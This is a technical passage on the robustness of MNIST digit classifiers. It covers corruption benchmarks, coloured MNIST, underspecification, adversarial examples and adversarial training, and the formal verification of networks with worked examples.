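| Rotation | 93.73% | 93.51% | 94.33% |
| Fog | 91.68% | 16.31% | 96.57% |
| Stripe | 91.47% | 30.30% | 75.36% |
| Outlines only | 67.17% | 78.47% | 73.98% |
| Translation (shifting) | 56.33% | 63.73% | 87.39% |
| Average of all 15 | 90.68% | 76.14% | 92.15% |

On the ordinary test images, the capsule network makes 17 fewer mistakes than the CNN. On images with added fog, the CNN still gets 92% right, while the capsule network gets 16%, not far above guessing. But the capsule network does better on shifted digits and on outlines, so neither network is more robust on every test. Each result comes from a single trained network, and other random seeds would give somewhat different figures, but a gap of about 75 points is unlikely to come from the seed.

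Mu and Gilmer report an average accuracy of 91.21% for the CNN, which counts the unaltered images as a sixteenth condition. On the 15 corruptions alone, the CNN averages 90.68%, so its error rate is about twelve times the usual one. The researchers chose corruptions that cause trouble for convolutional networks, so neither average estimates how the CNN would do in practice. This choice also makes it more surprising that the simple CNN had the highest average of the six models.

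Three of the others were CNNs trained to resist small changes chosen by an adversary. Their accuracy on brightened images was between 10% and 45%. Earlier work had found that one such network in effect rounds each pixel to black or white at the halfway point, which works on MNIST because most pixels are close to 0 or 255. If a corruption brightens the background past halfway, the whole image counts as ink. *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions* (2020) also reports severe drops in accuracy for adversarially trained networks. In that paper, training with random noise worked better than adversarial training, and the resulting networks did significantly better on MNIST-C than ordinary ones.

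When Mu and Gilmer trained the CNN further on a single corruption, its accuracy on that corruption rose to at least 98.5% in every case. Training on the other 30 corruptions instead raised accuracy on the omitted one by only 1.5 points on average, and lowered it for striped and rescaled digits. A test on foggy digits therefore shows how a network handles unfamiliar images only if its training data did not include fog.

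### Shifts, slants and centring

The simple CNN did worst on shifted digits, and all six networks got between 50% and 64% of them right. A convolutional network's feature maps shift along with the digit, but in a network like LeNet-5 they feed into fully connected layers, which have separate weights for each position. MNIST's digits are all centred, so those weights get little training on digits near the edge. The CNN reached 99.07% on shifted digits after training on them, so its design could handle them.

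Slanted digits caused much less trouble. MNIST contains plenty of slanted handwriting, and Castro, Tan and colleagues (2019), in *Morpho-MNIST*, give a way to measure it. For pixels of value $p$ in row $r$ and column $c$, with the centre of mass at $\bar r$ and $\bar c$, the slant $\alpha$ is

$$\alpha = \arctan\left(-\frac{\sum p\,(c-\bar c)(r-\bar r)}{\sum p\,(r-\bar r)^2}\right)$$

A stroke of three equally dark pixels, at (row, column) positions (10, 16), (14, 14) and (18, 12), has its centre of mass at (14, 14). In units of $p$, the upper sum is −8 + 0 − 8 = −16 and the lower sum is 16 + 0 + 16 = 32. The stroke therefore slants to the right by arctan(0.5), or about 27 degrees.

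The results suggest that networks are most accurate on altered digits when the changes resemble the variation in their training data. The results can't prove this, because nobody can say how far a digit must be shifted for the change to be as severe as a given slant. Rotation is also limited as a test, because a 6 turned upside down becomes a 9 and its original label is then wrong.

Even a very small shift can lower a network's accuracy. A rounding error in MNIST's processing left the average digit half a pixel off centre, and Yadav and Bottou found that networks trained on correctly centred images do substantially worse on the standard test set. The processing moves digits by whole pixels, so correct rounding would move about half of them by one pixel along the affected direction. For the stem in the earlier example, a one-pixel move turns the values 60, 253, 253, 85, 0 into 0, 60, 253,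 253, 85, so one pixel drops from 253 to 60 and another rises from 85 to 253.

Other small differences in processing hardly matter. Yadav and Bottou's reconstructed training images have slightly different greys from the originals, but the digits are nearly always in the same position. A version of LeNet-5 had an error of 0.81% on the standard test set when trained on the reconstructions and 0.82% when trained on the originals. Anyone who gets a disappointing score with their own processing code should therefore check the centring before assuming the network is the problem. The network's training images were centred more accurately than the test images, so its lower score doesn't mean it is worse at reading handwriting.

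### Thickness, swellings and breaks

Castro and colleagues also measure stroke thickness. Their program enlarges each image by a factor of four, makes every pixel black or white, and finds the centre line of each stroke. The thickness is twice the average distance from this line to the nearest edge. With these measurements they can thin the strokes of any digit by about 70%, double their thickness, make one spot swell, or cut three narrow breaks in the strokes.

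They trained four classifiers on ordinary digits and tested them on a mixture in which a third of the digits were ordinary, a third had swellings and a third had breaks. We can work out the accuracy on the altered digits if we assume that each classifier did as well as usual on the ordinary ones. For the MLP, which had 93.15% on the mixture and 97.97% on ordinary digits, it is

$$\frac{3 \times 93.15 - 97.97}{2} \approx 90.7$$

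| Classifier | Ordinary digits | Mixture | Altered digits (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN (LeNet-5) | 98.95% | 95.33% | 93.5% |
| MLP, two layers of 200 units | 97.97% | 93.15% | 90.7% |
| Five nearest neighbours | 96.25% | 95.22% | 94.7% |
| Support vector machine | 95.71% | 92.47% | 90.9% |

The nearest-neighbour method is third on ordinary digits and first on altered ones. Castro and colleagues think this is because a swelling or a break changes only a few pixels, so the distances between images stay about the same. A second experiment, in which they trained the same methods to tell altered digits from ordinary ones, supports this explanation. The CNN got 97.5% right and the nearest-neighbour method 65.1%. Always answering "altered" would have scored about 67%, so the nearest-neighbour method had learned nothing useful about the alterations. This fits with the alterations having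 little effect on how it classifies digits.

The researchers also tested whether a network's uncertainty reveals a change in stroke thickness. They trained LeNet-5 only on digits with strokes thinner than 3 pixels, then tested it on digits of all thicknesses. To measure its uncertainty, they ran each image through the network many times with random units switched off and compared the outputs. The uncertainty rose for strokes thicker than about 5 pixels but did not jump at 3. If we pick one digit at random from each side of the 3-pixel limit, the thicker one has the higher uncertainty only 67% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Someone relying on this measure would often miss digits thicker than any in the training set.

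### Handwriting from another source

The oldest test of this kind on digits like MNIST's is the NIST competition, in which programs trained on Census employees' handwriting did much worse on high-school students' handwriting. The 50,000 recovered test digits can't be used to test a network on a new group of writers, because they come from the same two groups as MNIST's digits.

A new collection of digits usually changes several things at once. The writers may be older or come from another country, where people put a bar through the 7 or a long upstroke on the 1. The pen, paper, scanner, scaling and centring may also differ. If accuracy drops, we can't tell which difference is responsible. It helps to process the new digits the way MNIST did, including the inversion to white on black, the 20 by 20 box and the centring error. Most of the remaining drop must then come from the handwriting or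 the scanning. To measure the effect of centring alone, we can centre the new digits correctly and test the same network again.

D'Amour and colleagues describe a medical case that resembles a change of scanner. They trained ten versions of a network to detect an eye disease in photographs of the retina. The versions differed only in the random starting weights of the last training stage. Their performance varied more on photographs from a type of camera not used in training than on the ordinary test photographs. Two versions assigned similar probabilities of disease for the familiar cameras but clearly different ones for the new camera. The researchers would therefore have learned little about the other versions by testing only one on the new camera.

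### Digits that could be either of two

Some test images have no single right answer, and a network's behaviour on these doesn't affect its score much. In *Examining Neural Network Behavior at the Classification Boundary*, Vlaar (2021) studied such images by using a GAN to generate images that gradually turn one digit into another. A GAN is a pair of networks in which one learns to make images that the other can't tell from real ones. Vlaar showed the generated images to human volunteers and various networks, and found that networks with the same accuracy on the MNIST test set behaved differently on them.

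Networks with higher test accuracy misclassified fewer of the generated images. Their answers on images that people found difficult also changed less when they were retrained. This consistency isn't necessarily good. If half of all people read an image as a 4 and half as a 9, a network that answers 9 with 99% confidence after every retraining is consistent but far too confident. Vlaar leaves open how a network should behave on such images. An obvious option is to give both digits substantial probability, but test accuracy doesn't reward this.

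A generator designed to produce ambiguous images doesn't always succeed, so people need to check its output. *Generating and Detecting True Ambiguity* (2022) describes a generator called AmbiGuess. The researchers reviewed 300 of its MNIST images by eye and judged only a few to be bad. In one good image, the top stroke of a 7 merges with a 0, and both digits are clearly visible. In a borderline image that mixes a 1 and a 4, a viewer can recognise both digits only if they already know that both should be there.

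### Coloured digits

The tests so far change the image but keep the cues that identify the digit. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky et al., 2019) instead uses coloured MNIST, in which an added colour cue predicts the label during training but misleads the network during testing.

The task has two classes, one for the digits 0 to 4 and one for 5 to 9. The researchers first gave each image the label for its digit and flipped a quarter of the labels at random. They then coloured images green for the first label and red for the second, but swapped the colour in 20% of the images in one training set, 10% in the other and 90% in the test set.

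A 3 whose label was not flipped is green 80% of the time in one training set and 90% in the other, but red 90% of the time in the test set. A network that has learned to classify by colour would therefore usually put it in the class for 5 to 9 there.

A rule that uses only the digit's shape is right whenever the label was not flipped, which is 75% of the time in every set. A rule that uses only colour is right 80% and 90% of the time in the two training sets, or 85% on average, but only 10% of the time in testing. Combining the two cues doesn't raise training accuracy above 85%, because colour is more likely to be right when they conflict.

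| Rule or network | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Colour only (calculated) | 85% | 10% |
| Shape only (calculated) | 75% | 75% |
| MLP, ordinary training | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| MLP, ordinary training on grey images | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| MLP, invariant risk minimization | 70.8% | 66.9% |

The MLP with ordinary training scored slightly higher in training than any rule based on colour and shape could, so it must have memorised some of the flipped labels. Its test accuracy of 17.1% is well below the 50% expected from guessing, which shows that it relied mostly on colour. It would probably have scored near 85% on new images coloured like the training images, higher than a network that used only shape.

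Now suppose we flip no labels and colour every digit from 0 to 4 green and every digit from 5 to 9 red, in both the training and test sets. The colour rule and the shape rule each score 100%, and more test images of the same kind wouldn't help us tell them apart, because the two rules agree on every one. We could tell them apart with a red 3, which they would classify differently.

Invariant risk minimization (IRM), the method in the last row, uses the fact that colour was more reliable in one training set than in the other. It discourages the use of colour by penalising a network if the best way to turn its internal result into an answer differs between the two sets. IRM comes close to matching the network that never saw colour. But in *Robust Classification under Class-Dependent Domain Shift* (2020), it did no better than ordinary training on a different coloured version of MNIST, while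 removing the colour worked perfectly. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) also reports failures of the practical version of the method. Removing colour is safer if we already know that it is misleading.

### Is the network to blame?

One could argue that using colour was not a mistake on the MLP's part. Its training rewarded correct labels, and colour predicted them better than shape did. Only the researchers knew that the relation between colour and label would reverse. They could also have made shape the unreliable cue, and *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* includes versions of the task in which colour is the stable cue. Relying on shape would then be the mistake, and a picture of a red 3 does not show whether colour or shape is the right cue.

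The objection seems correct for coloured MNIST. The fault lies in the training data, or in using the network where those data no longer apply. D'Amour and colleagues call this a structural failure, because the rule that best predicts the training labels differs from the rule people want. They argue that networks trained in the same way should then fail in the same way. The ten MLPs behind the 17.1% did, with a standard deviation of only 0.6 points.

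But the objection doesn't apply when the training data favour neither rule. D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many different functions with about the same accuracy on new data from the same distribution. Arbitrary choices such as the random seed then determine which function it returns, and the functions may behave very differently on data from other distributions.

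They illustrate this with a standard model of epidemics. At the start, the number of infected people $I$ grows according to

$$\frac{dI}{dt} \approx \left(\beta - \frac{1}{D}\right) I$$

where $\beta$ is the rate of transmission and $D$ is how many days a person stays infectious. Early case counts reveal only the difference $\beta - 1/D$. For example, $\beta = 0.3$ with $D = 10$ and $\beta = 0.4$ with $D = 5$ both give 0.2, so they fit the early data equally well. But the full model predicts that about 30% of the population will be infected at the peak in the first case and about 15% in the second.

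D'Amour and colleagues looked for the same problem in neural networks by training 50 copies of ResNet-50, a convolutional network, on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The copies differed only in their random seed. Accuracy on the usual test photographs averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same photographs, it averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. Copies that were more accurate on the usual photographs were not reliably better on the pixelated ones.

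The copies also disagreed more on unfamiliar images. Two of them disagreed on 16% of the ordinary test photographs and on 51% of ObjectNet, a set of photographs of everyday objects in unusual positions and settings. Part of the increase comes from the choice of classes, since they already disagreed on 24.5% of the ordinary photographs of the same kinds of object.

The data can't explain these differences, because all 50 copies had the same data. We also can't call any copy defective for following its training. Ordinary test accuracy is not enough for choosing among them, so anyone who needs a network to handle pixelated images has to test it on pixelated images.

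### Choosing the tests

A useful stress test starts from a written requirement. For a machine that reads forms, the requirement might be that moving a digit by up to three pixels must not change the answer. We can check this by comparing the network's answer for each image, $f(x_i)$, with its answer for the shifted image, $f(T(x_i))$. This is often better than comparing accuracy before and after the shift, because a shift may correct some answers while spoiling others. If it corrects 50 of the 10,000 test answers and spoils 60, accuracy falls by only 0.1 points, but at least 110 answers have changed.

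Testing a change at several strengths is more informative than testing it at one, since two networks may do equally well when digits are shifted by one pixel but differ greatly at three. Someone should check a sample of the altered images to make sure the labels still hold. The training data also must not include the chosen changes if the aim is to learn how a network handles unfamiliar images, though training on shifted digits makes sense if the aim is only to have the network read them.

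We can test some requirements without altering images by dividing the existing test set by some property, such as the writer's group or the slant, and comparing the accuracies. D'Amour and colleagues did this by skin type for networks that classify skin conditions. They cautioned that accuracy varies more by chance in small groups, and only one of the four groups they examined showed differences between retrained networks that chance didn't easily explain.

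Each test is worth repeating on networks that differ only in their random seed. The MNIST-C figures are for six networks that differ in design or training method, so they don't show how much the accuracy of a single CNN design on foggy digits would vary from seed to seed. Small networks train quickly on MNIST, so this variation is easy to measure. If all the copies of a network fail on shifted digits, the design or the training data need to change. If only some fail, the test can be used to choose among them, but measuring how good the chosen copy is then requires new shifted digits.

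## Testing with small changes, and proving the answer stays the same

Noise, fog and shifts alter a digit without regard to the network being tested. An adversarial example is an image that someone has altered slightly to change the network's answer but not a person's. To find one, we search the images close to a test digit for one the network misclassifies, which requires a definition of "close".

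Two measures are common. With pixel values scaled to lie between 0 and 1, let $x$ be the original image and $x'$ the altered one. The first measure is the largest change to any pixel:

$$\|x'-x\|_\infty = \max_i |x'_i - x_i|$$

The second is the Euclidean distance, which the nearest-neighbour method also uses to compare images.

Which of two altered images is closer to the original depends on whether we measure the largest change to any pixel or the Euclidean distance. If we change every pixel by 0.1, the largest change is 0.1 and the Euclidean distance is $0.1 \times \sqrt{784}$, or 2.8. If we turn two blank pixels fully to ink, the largest change is 1 but the Euclidean distance is only 1.4.

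### How tiny changes add up

Suppose a linear classifier reads an image of a 4 correctly, with a logit for 4 that is 1.0 higher than its logit for 9. Let $d_i$ be pixel $i$'s weight toward 4 minus its weight toward 9. If we may change each pixel by at most $\varepsilon$, the best way to reduce the lead is to lower every pixel with a positive $d_i$ and raise every pixel with a negative one. Every pixel then pushes in the same direction:

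$$\text{change in lead} = -\varepsilon \sum_{i=1}^{784} |d_i|$$

Suppose every $d_i$ has size 0.1 (an invented figure) and $\varepsilon$ is 10 of the 255 grey levels, or 0.039. Each pixel changes the lead by only 0.0039, but all 784 together change it by 3.1. The lead falls from 1.0 to −2.1, and the classifier answers 9.

This slightly overstates what the attacker can do, because a blank pixel can't become any lighter and a fully inked one can't become any darker. Most MNIST pixels are close to one of these limits, so perhaps half of the changes are unavailable. The other half still lower the lead by about 1.5, which is enough to change the answer.

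If we choose each pixel's direction by tossing a coin, most of the changes cancel out. Their sum has a standard deviation of $0.0039 \times \sqrt{784}$, or 0.11, so changing the answer would take a sum about nine standard deviations from zero. A classifier can therefore withstand a lot of random noise and still fail on a much smaller, deliberately chosen change.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argue that the same sum explains adversarial examples for neural networks. The logits of a ReLU network are weighted sums of the pixels as long as no hidden unit switches between zero and a positive output, and small changes switch few units. To find the right direction for each pixel, we can continue backpropagation one step further than in training, from the first layer's weights to the pixels themselves. Goodfellow and colleagues then move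 every pixel by the same amount in the direction that raises the loss:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\!\left(\frac{\partial L}{\partial x}\right)$$

This attack, called the fast gradient sign method, needs only one forward and one backward pass per image. It can also change pixels that are blank in every training image, and the weights attached to those pixels may still have their random starting values.

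### The first attacks on MNIST networks

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues introduced the term "adversarial example" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They looked for the smallest change to an image, measured by Euclidean distance, that would make a network give a chosen wrong answer while keeping all pixels between 0 and 1. They had no practical way to solve this exactly, so they minimised a weighted sum of the size of the change and the loss for the wrong answer, and adjusted the weighting until the answer changed. They found such a change for every image they tried.

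The table gives the average change needed to bring each classifier's accuracy on the training images down to zero. The paper reports this as a root-mean-square change per pixel, and multiplying that by 28 gives the Euclidean distance.

| Classifier | Test error | Change per pixel | Euclidean distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, light penalty on large weights | 7.4% | 0.062 | 1.7 |
| Linear, very heavy penalty | 20% | 0.14 | 3.9 |
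| MLP, two layers of 100 units | 1.64% | 0.058 | 1.6 |
| MLP, two layers of 200 units | 1.54% | 0.065 | 1.8 |

The MLPs make less than a quarter as many test errors as the first linear classifier, but adversarial changes of about the same size fool them. The classifier that takes the largest changes to fool has by far the highest test error. Random noise of 0.1 per pixel, which is larger than the adversarial changes for either MLP, caused no errors in the MLPs on the same kind of images.

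*A Geometric Framework for Adversarial Vulnerability in Machine Learning* (2024) repeats the attack on a network with two layers of 200 units and reports an average change of 0.089 over 900 adversarial examples, over a third more than the original figure. The new network may have been harder to fool, or the search may have been less thorough. An attack proves only that a change of the size it found is enough to alter the network's answer, and a better search may find a smaller one.

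Goodfellow and colleagues allowed each pixel to change by 0.25. A linear classifier with softmax then got 99.9% of the test images wrong. A maxout network, in which each hidden unit outputs the largest of several weighted sums, got 89.4% wrong, with an average confidence of 97.6%. People can still read these images because MNIST digits are nearly black and white, so a change of 0.25 leaves the ink clearly distinct from the paper.

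### Do different networks fail on the same images?

Szegedy and colleagues also tested whether an image that fools one network fools another. They split the training set in half, then trained two different MLPs on the first half and a third on the second half. The third had the same design as the first. All three had test errors of 2.0% or 2.1%. The researchers then altered the test images until the first network got every one wrong, and gave the altered images to the other two.

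| Change to the test images | First network | Other design, same half | Same design, other half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial, about 0.06 per pixel | 100% wrong | 26.2% wrong | 5.9% wrong |
| Random noise, 0.06 per pixel | 2.2% | 2.6% | 2.4% |
| Adversarial, enlarged to 0.1 | 100% | 98% | 43% |
| Random noise, 0.1 per pixel | 2.6% | 2.8% | 2.7% |

With the smaller changes, the networks disagree on most of the altered images, even though their test scores are nearly equal. Their weaknesses still overlap far more than they would by chance. The third network was trained on none of the first network's images, yet the enlarged changes fool it about 16 times as often as noise does.

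Something in the digits themselves may cause this overlap. *Ironing Out the Squiggles*, an essay on adversarial examples, describes an experiment by Ilyas and colleagues in which a network trained only on adversarially altered pictures did well on ordinary ones. Its training set included birds altered to look like bicycles to another network, and bicycles altered to look like birds. The slight pixel patterns that people overlook must therefore help identify real objects. A network that relies on them is doing what its training rewarded, much like the MLP that used colour in coloured MNIST.

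But the essay also describes a case in which imprecise learning is the cause. Gilmer and colleagues trained a network to separate points on a high-dimensional sphere of radius 1 from points on a surrounding sphere of radius 1.3. The network made no mistakes on 10 million random points. However, its decision boundary was an ellipsoid that, along most of its axes, lay inside the inner sphere or outside the outer one. The network would therefore get some points on the spheres wrong, but they were so rare that random sampling missed them. Both explanations seem to be partly right, and neither kind of fault lowers the test score.

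### Adversarial training

An obvious defence is to train the network on adversarial examples. Goodfellow and colleagues computed fresh ones at every step and gave them half the weight in the loss. A maxout network's error rate on images altered by the fast gradient sign method fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Its error on unaltered test images also fell, from 1.14% to an average of 0.78% over five random seeds. Training with random noise of the same size instead left the error on adversarial examples between 86% and 91%, as we would expect if random changes mostly cancel out.

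Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, turned this into a general procedure. They looked for weights $\theta$ that give the lowest average loss when an attacker chooses the worst permitted change $\delta$ to each image:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right]$$

For MNIST they set $\varepsilon$ to 0.3. To approximate the inner maximum, they use an attack called projected gradient descent. It starts from a random image in the permitted region and takes 40 steps, each of which moves every pixel by 0.01 in the direction that raises the loss. If a pixel ends up more than 0.3 from its original value, the attack moves it back to the limit. They then update the weights on the resulting image.

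After ordinary training, their convolutional network classified 99.2% of the test images correctly, but only 6.4% after the fast gradient sign method altered them. The next table shows results for the same design after adversarial training.

| Attack, with pixel changes of up to 0.3 | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 98.8% |
| One step | 95.6% |
| 40 steps | 93.2% |
| 100 steps | 91.8% |
| 100 steps, 20 random starts | 89.3% |

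The network is the same in every row, so the drop from 95.6% to 89.3% comes entirely from searching harder for adversarial examples. The true worst-case accuracy is at most 89.3%. Researchers have also had to lower their confidence in many other defences, because these only made adversarial examples harder to find. For example, if a network gives its chosen answer a probability very close to 1 on nearly every image, the gradient is almost zero and an attack that follows it fails, even if an adversarial example is close by.

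Adversarial training also needs larger networks. Mądry and colleagues found that small networks trained this way gave the same answer for every image, although they could learn to classify the digits with ordinary training. Robustness takes a larger network because the boundary has to stay out of the region around each image as well as separate the images.

The protection ended close to the limit used in training. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Large Perturbations* (2020) reports that a network trained this way had 91% accuracy at 0.3 but 15% at 0.4. No network can do well above 0.5, because the attacker can then turn every digit into the same uniform grey image.

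### Robust by one measure and fragile by another

Mądry and colleagues trained their network to resist changes in which no pixel changes by more than a set amount. Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018) tested whether it was robust in a broader sense in *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST*. They attacked it and five other classifiers, measuring the size of a change in three ways. The third measure counts how many pixels changed, regardless of how much. The accuracies below are for the most effective combination of attacks.

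| Classifier | Unaltered | Pixel change up to 0.3 | Euclidean distance up to 1.5 | Up to 12 pixels changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CNN | 99.1% | 0% | 8% | 19% |
| CNN on black-and-white images | 98.5% | 64% | 3% | 38% |
| Nearest neighbour | 96.9% | 22% | 53% | 34% |
| CNN of Mądry and colleagues | 98.8% | 88% | 35% | 0% |
| Analysis by synthesis | 99.0% | 8% | 80% | 78% |
| Analysis by synthesis, black-and-white | 99.0% | 77% | 39% | 82% |

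The adversarially trained network is the best of the six under the first measure and the worst under the third. Changing four well-chosen pixels was enough to fool it on half the images, while the ordinary CNN required nine.

The permitted regions have different shapes, which helps explain this. Changing every pixel by 0.3 gives a Euclidean distance of 8.4, well over the limit of 1.5. Flipping two pixels completely gives a distance of only 1.4, but each of those pixels changes by 1, which exceeds the 0.3 limit. Neither region contains the other, so training on one doesn't cover much of the other.

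The second row suggests that much of the protection may come from rounding pixels to black or white, which also made such networks fail on brightened digits. Rounding gives 64% accuracy under the first measure without adversarial training, but it doesn't give this protection when a few pixels change completely.

Mądry and colleagues reported that their network also kept quite good accuracy at Euclidean distances as large as 4.5, but Schott and colleagues found adversarial examples for it at a median distance of 1.4. The results differ because the earlier attack followed the gradient, while the most successful of the new ones, the Boundary Attack, uses only the network's answers. The new result is more reliable, because an adversarial example at a short distance proves that the network can be fooled there, even if many other searches failed. It also weakens an argument in *Ironing Out the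 Squiggles*, which relies on the earlier test. The essay shows digits altered by a distance of about 4, where the attack removed part of the loop of a 9. It takes them as a sign that the network sees digits as people do, but the closer adversarial examples made little sense to people.

The method in the last two rows trains a separate model to draw each digit. Given an image, it searches for the closest drawing each of the ten models can produce, then chooses the digit whose model fits the image best. Most of its adversarial examples look like something between two digits. Schott and colleagues acknowledge that the method's structure blocks ordinary gradients, which might give it an unfair advantage, although they designed an attack specifically for it. In a preliminary experiment on CIFAR-10, it reached only 54% test accuracy.

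### How far away the boundary is

We can also describe all of this in terms of the decision boundary. The boundary between digits $i$ and $j$ consists of the images where their logits are equal:

$$B_{ij} = \{x : s_i(x) = s_j(x)\}$$

For a linear classifier, the Euclidean distance to this boundary is the lead divided by the Euclidean length of the vector of weight differences. In the earlier example, that is 1.0/2.8, or 0.36. Neural networks have no such formula, so researchers have to search for the nearest point on the boundary.

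In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) looked for the shortest change to an image that alters the network's answer, then the shortest one at right angles to it, then the shortest one at right angles to both, and so on. They worked mostly on CIFAR-10 but repeated the search on 500 MNIST test images, with one network trained in the ordinary way and one trained adversarially. The table gives each network's accuracy when an attacker may use only the change at a given place in this sequence and may move the image a Euclidean distance of at most 2.

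| Direction | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 98.59% | 98.56% |
| First (nearest) | 1.77% | 68.99% |
| Second | 18.34% | 89.30% |
| Third | 47.91% | 95.01% |
| Fifth | 83.54% | 97.57% |

The two networks have almost identical test accuracies, but at a distance of 2 one classifies almost no images correctly, while the other classifies more than two thirds correctly. A test score therefore determines little about how a network classifies the images around the test digits.

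For about half the images, the ordinary network's boundary also lies within a distance of 2 in at least three independent directions. Paiton and colleagues argue that the boundary stays close over large, continuous regions, whereas Szegedy and colleagues had suggested that adversarial examples sit in rare pockets that random sampling is unlikely to hit. The evidence from Paiton's group is strongest on CIFAR-10, where they found 50 such directions for every image they tested. On MNIST they found fewer than 30 for over 95% of the images. Many MNIST pixels are already at 0 or 1, so a search often reaches the limits of the allowed pixel values before it reaches the boundary.

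The researchers trained each kind of MNIST network with five random seeds. For the image they examined, the distances to the networks' boundaries varied less between seeds than between images. How a network was trained had more effect than its architecture or its test accuracy. Similar distances don't mean that the seeds produced the same function, because two networks can be equally far from their boundaries in different directions.

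### Changes the network should notice

Robustness so far has meant keeping the same answer, but a network should change its answer if the altered image shows a different digit. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, showed that failing to do so is also common. They could alter what almost any MNIST image shows without changing the activations of the network's hidden units, and therefore without changing its answer. They attribute this partly to the cross-entropy loss, which encourages a network to use enough cues to get the training labels right but not to use the others.

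Making a network resist small pixel changes can make it worse at recognizing when such changes turn one digit into another. Suppose we want the answer to stay the same for all pixel changes of up to 0.4. We start with a 4 with an open top, draw the missing top stroke at an ink level of 0.4, and fade the existing ink from 1.0 to 0.6. No pixel has changed by more than 0.4, but the picture now shows a pale 9. A network that resists small changes by rounding pixels at the halfway point would turn the new stroke back into blank paper and the faded ink back into full ink. This would restore the original 4 exactly, so the network would give the same answer for both pictures.

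In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020), Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues made small changes that altered the label human judges gave an image, while adversarially trained networks kept their original answers. Defences against ordinary adversarial examples made networks more prone to this error because they treat every image within a fixed distance of a 4 as a 4. No single distance suits every digit, since some 4s are one short stroke from being a 9 and others are not. People could label the altered images instead, but as a commenter on *Ironing Out the Squiggles* points out, that is slow and costly.

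Schott and colleagues propose a standard that accounts for both failures. They would call MNIST solved when a network is at least 99% accurate and the smallest changes that alter its answer produce images that could belong to either digit. The network's boundary between digits would then be roughly where people would put it.

### Bounding every unit

Verification aims to prove that a region contains no adversarial examples, which a failed attack can't do. It tries to show that the correct digit has the highest logit for every image in the region. There are far too many images to test one at a time, so the proof uses ranges of values.

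If each pixel can lie anywhere between a lower and an upper limit, we can work out limits for each hidden unit. To find a weighted sum's highest value, we use the upper limit of every input with a positive weight and the lower limit of every input with a negative one. For its lowest value, we do the opposite. The ReLU then replaces any negative limit with zero, and we repeat the calculation for the next layer. If the correct digit's lead over each other digit has a lower limit above zero, the answer can't change.

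Here is an example with two pixels and two hidden units. The pixels are $x_1 = 0.5$ and $x_2 = 0.4$, each may change by 0.1, and the network computes

$$h_1 = \max(0,\ x_1 - x_2), \qquad h_2 = \max(0,\ x_1 + x_2 - 0.5)$$

$$\text{lead} = 0.55 + h_1 - h_2$$

For the original image the lead is 0.55 + 0.1 − 0.4 = 0.25.

| Quantity | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| $x_2$ | 0.3 | 0.5 |
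| $x_1 - x_2$ | −0.1 | 0.3 |
| $h_1$ | 0 | 0.3 |
| $h_2$ | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Lead | −0.05 | 0.65 |

The lower limit is negative, so this method doesn't prove that the answer stays the same. But the method combines the lowest $h_1$ with the highest $h_2$, and no image produces both. The highest $h_2$ requires $x_1$ to be 0.6, while $h_1$ is zero only if $x_1$ is no larger than $x_2$, which is at most 0.5.

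To get the exact answer, we consider separately the images where the first unit is on and those where it is off. The second unit is always on. If the first is on, the lead is

$$0.55 + (x_1 - x_2) - (x_1 + x_2 - 0.5) = 1.05 - 2x_2$$

Since $x_2$ is at most 0.5, this is at least 0.05. If the first unit is off, $x_1$ is no larger than $x_2$, so the lead, $1.05 - x_1 - x_2$, is also at least 0.05. The lead is positive in both cases, which proves that no permitted change alters the answer.

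The simple limits prove that the answer stays the same only for changes below 0.075, while the exact method proves it for changes up to 0.125. For larger changes, the exact method produces an adversarial example. With changes of up to 0.15, for instance, both pixels can be 0.55, which makes the lead −0.05.

Each hidden unit that could be either on or off doubles the number of cases. The MLP with 128 hidden units could have up to $2^{128}$, although the simple limits usually settle many of the units in advance. Mixed-integer programming, a standard optimisation technique, can rule out large groups of cases at once. For a unit whose weighted sum $z$ lies between $l < 0$ and $u > 0$, it introduces a variable $a$ that must be 0 or 1:

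$$h \ge 0, \quad h \ge z, \quad h \le u\,a, \quad h \le z - l(1-a)$$

These conditions force $h$ to equal $z$ if $a$ is 1 and zero if $a$ is 0. For each of the nine other digits, the solver then looks for the permitted image with the smallest lead over that digit.

### What has been proved for MNIST

Szegedy and colleagues already noted that a network's weights can guarantee the absence of adversarial examples. For each layer, they computed the most that it can stretch the distance between two inputs. Multiplying these factors gives a limit $L$ for the whole network. If the correct digit leads by $m$, no change smaller than

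$$\frac{m}{\sqrt{2}\,L}$$

in Euclidean distance can alter the answer. The trouble is that the layers rarely all stretch the same change by the maximum amount. The factors they list for the eight layers of AlexNet multiply to about 790,000, so a lead of 10 would guarantee the answer only up to a distance of 0.000009.

Later guarantees were more useful. Schott and colleagues cite 2017 work by Hein and Andriushchenko, whose MNIST network had 99% accuracy and an average guaranteed Euclidean distance of 0.48, meaning that no smaller change to the image could alter the network's answer. They calculate 0.69 for their own method, assuming its search finds the best possible drawing of each digit. Attacks on that method needed a median distance of 2.3, far above the guaranteed distance.

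Exact methods can determine whether any change within a set limit alters a network's answer, so their results don't depend on the strength of an attack. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, checked an MNIST network for pixel changes of up to 0.1. They found adversarial examples for 4.38% of the test images and proved that there were none for the rest.

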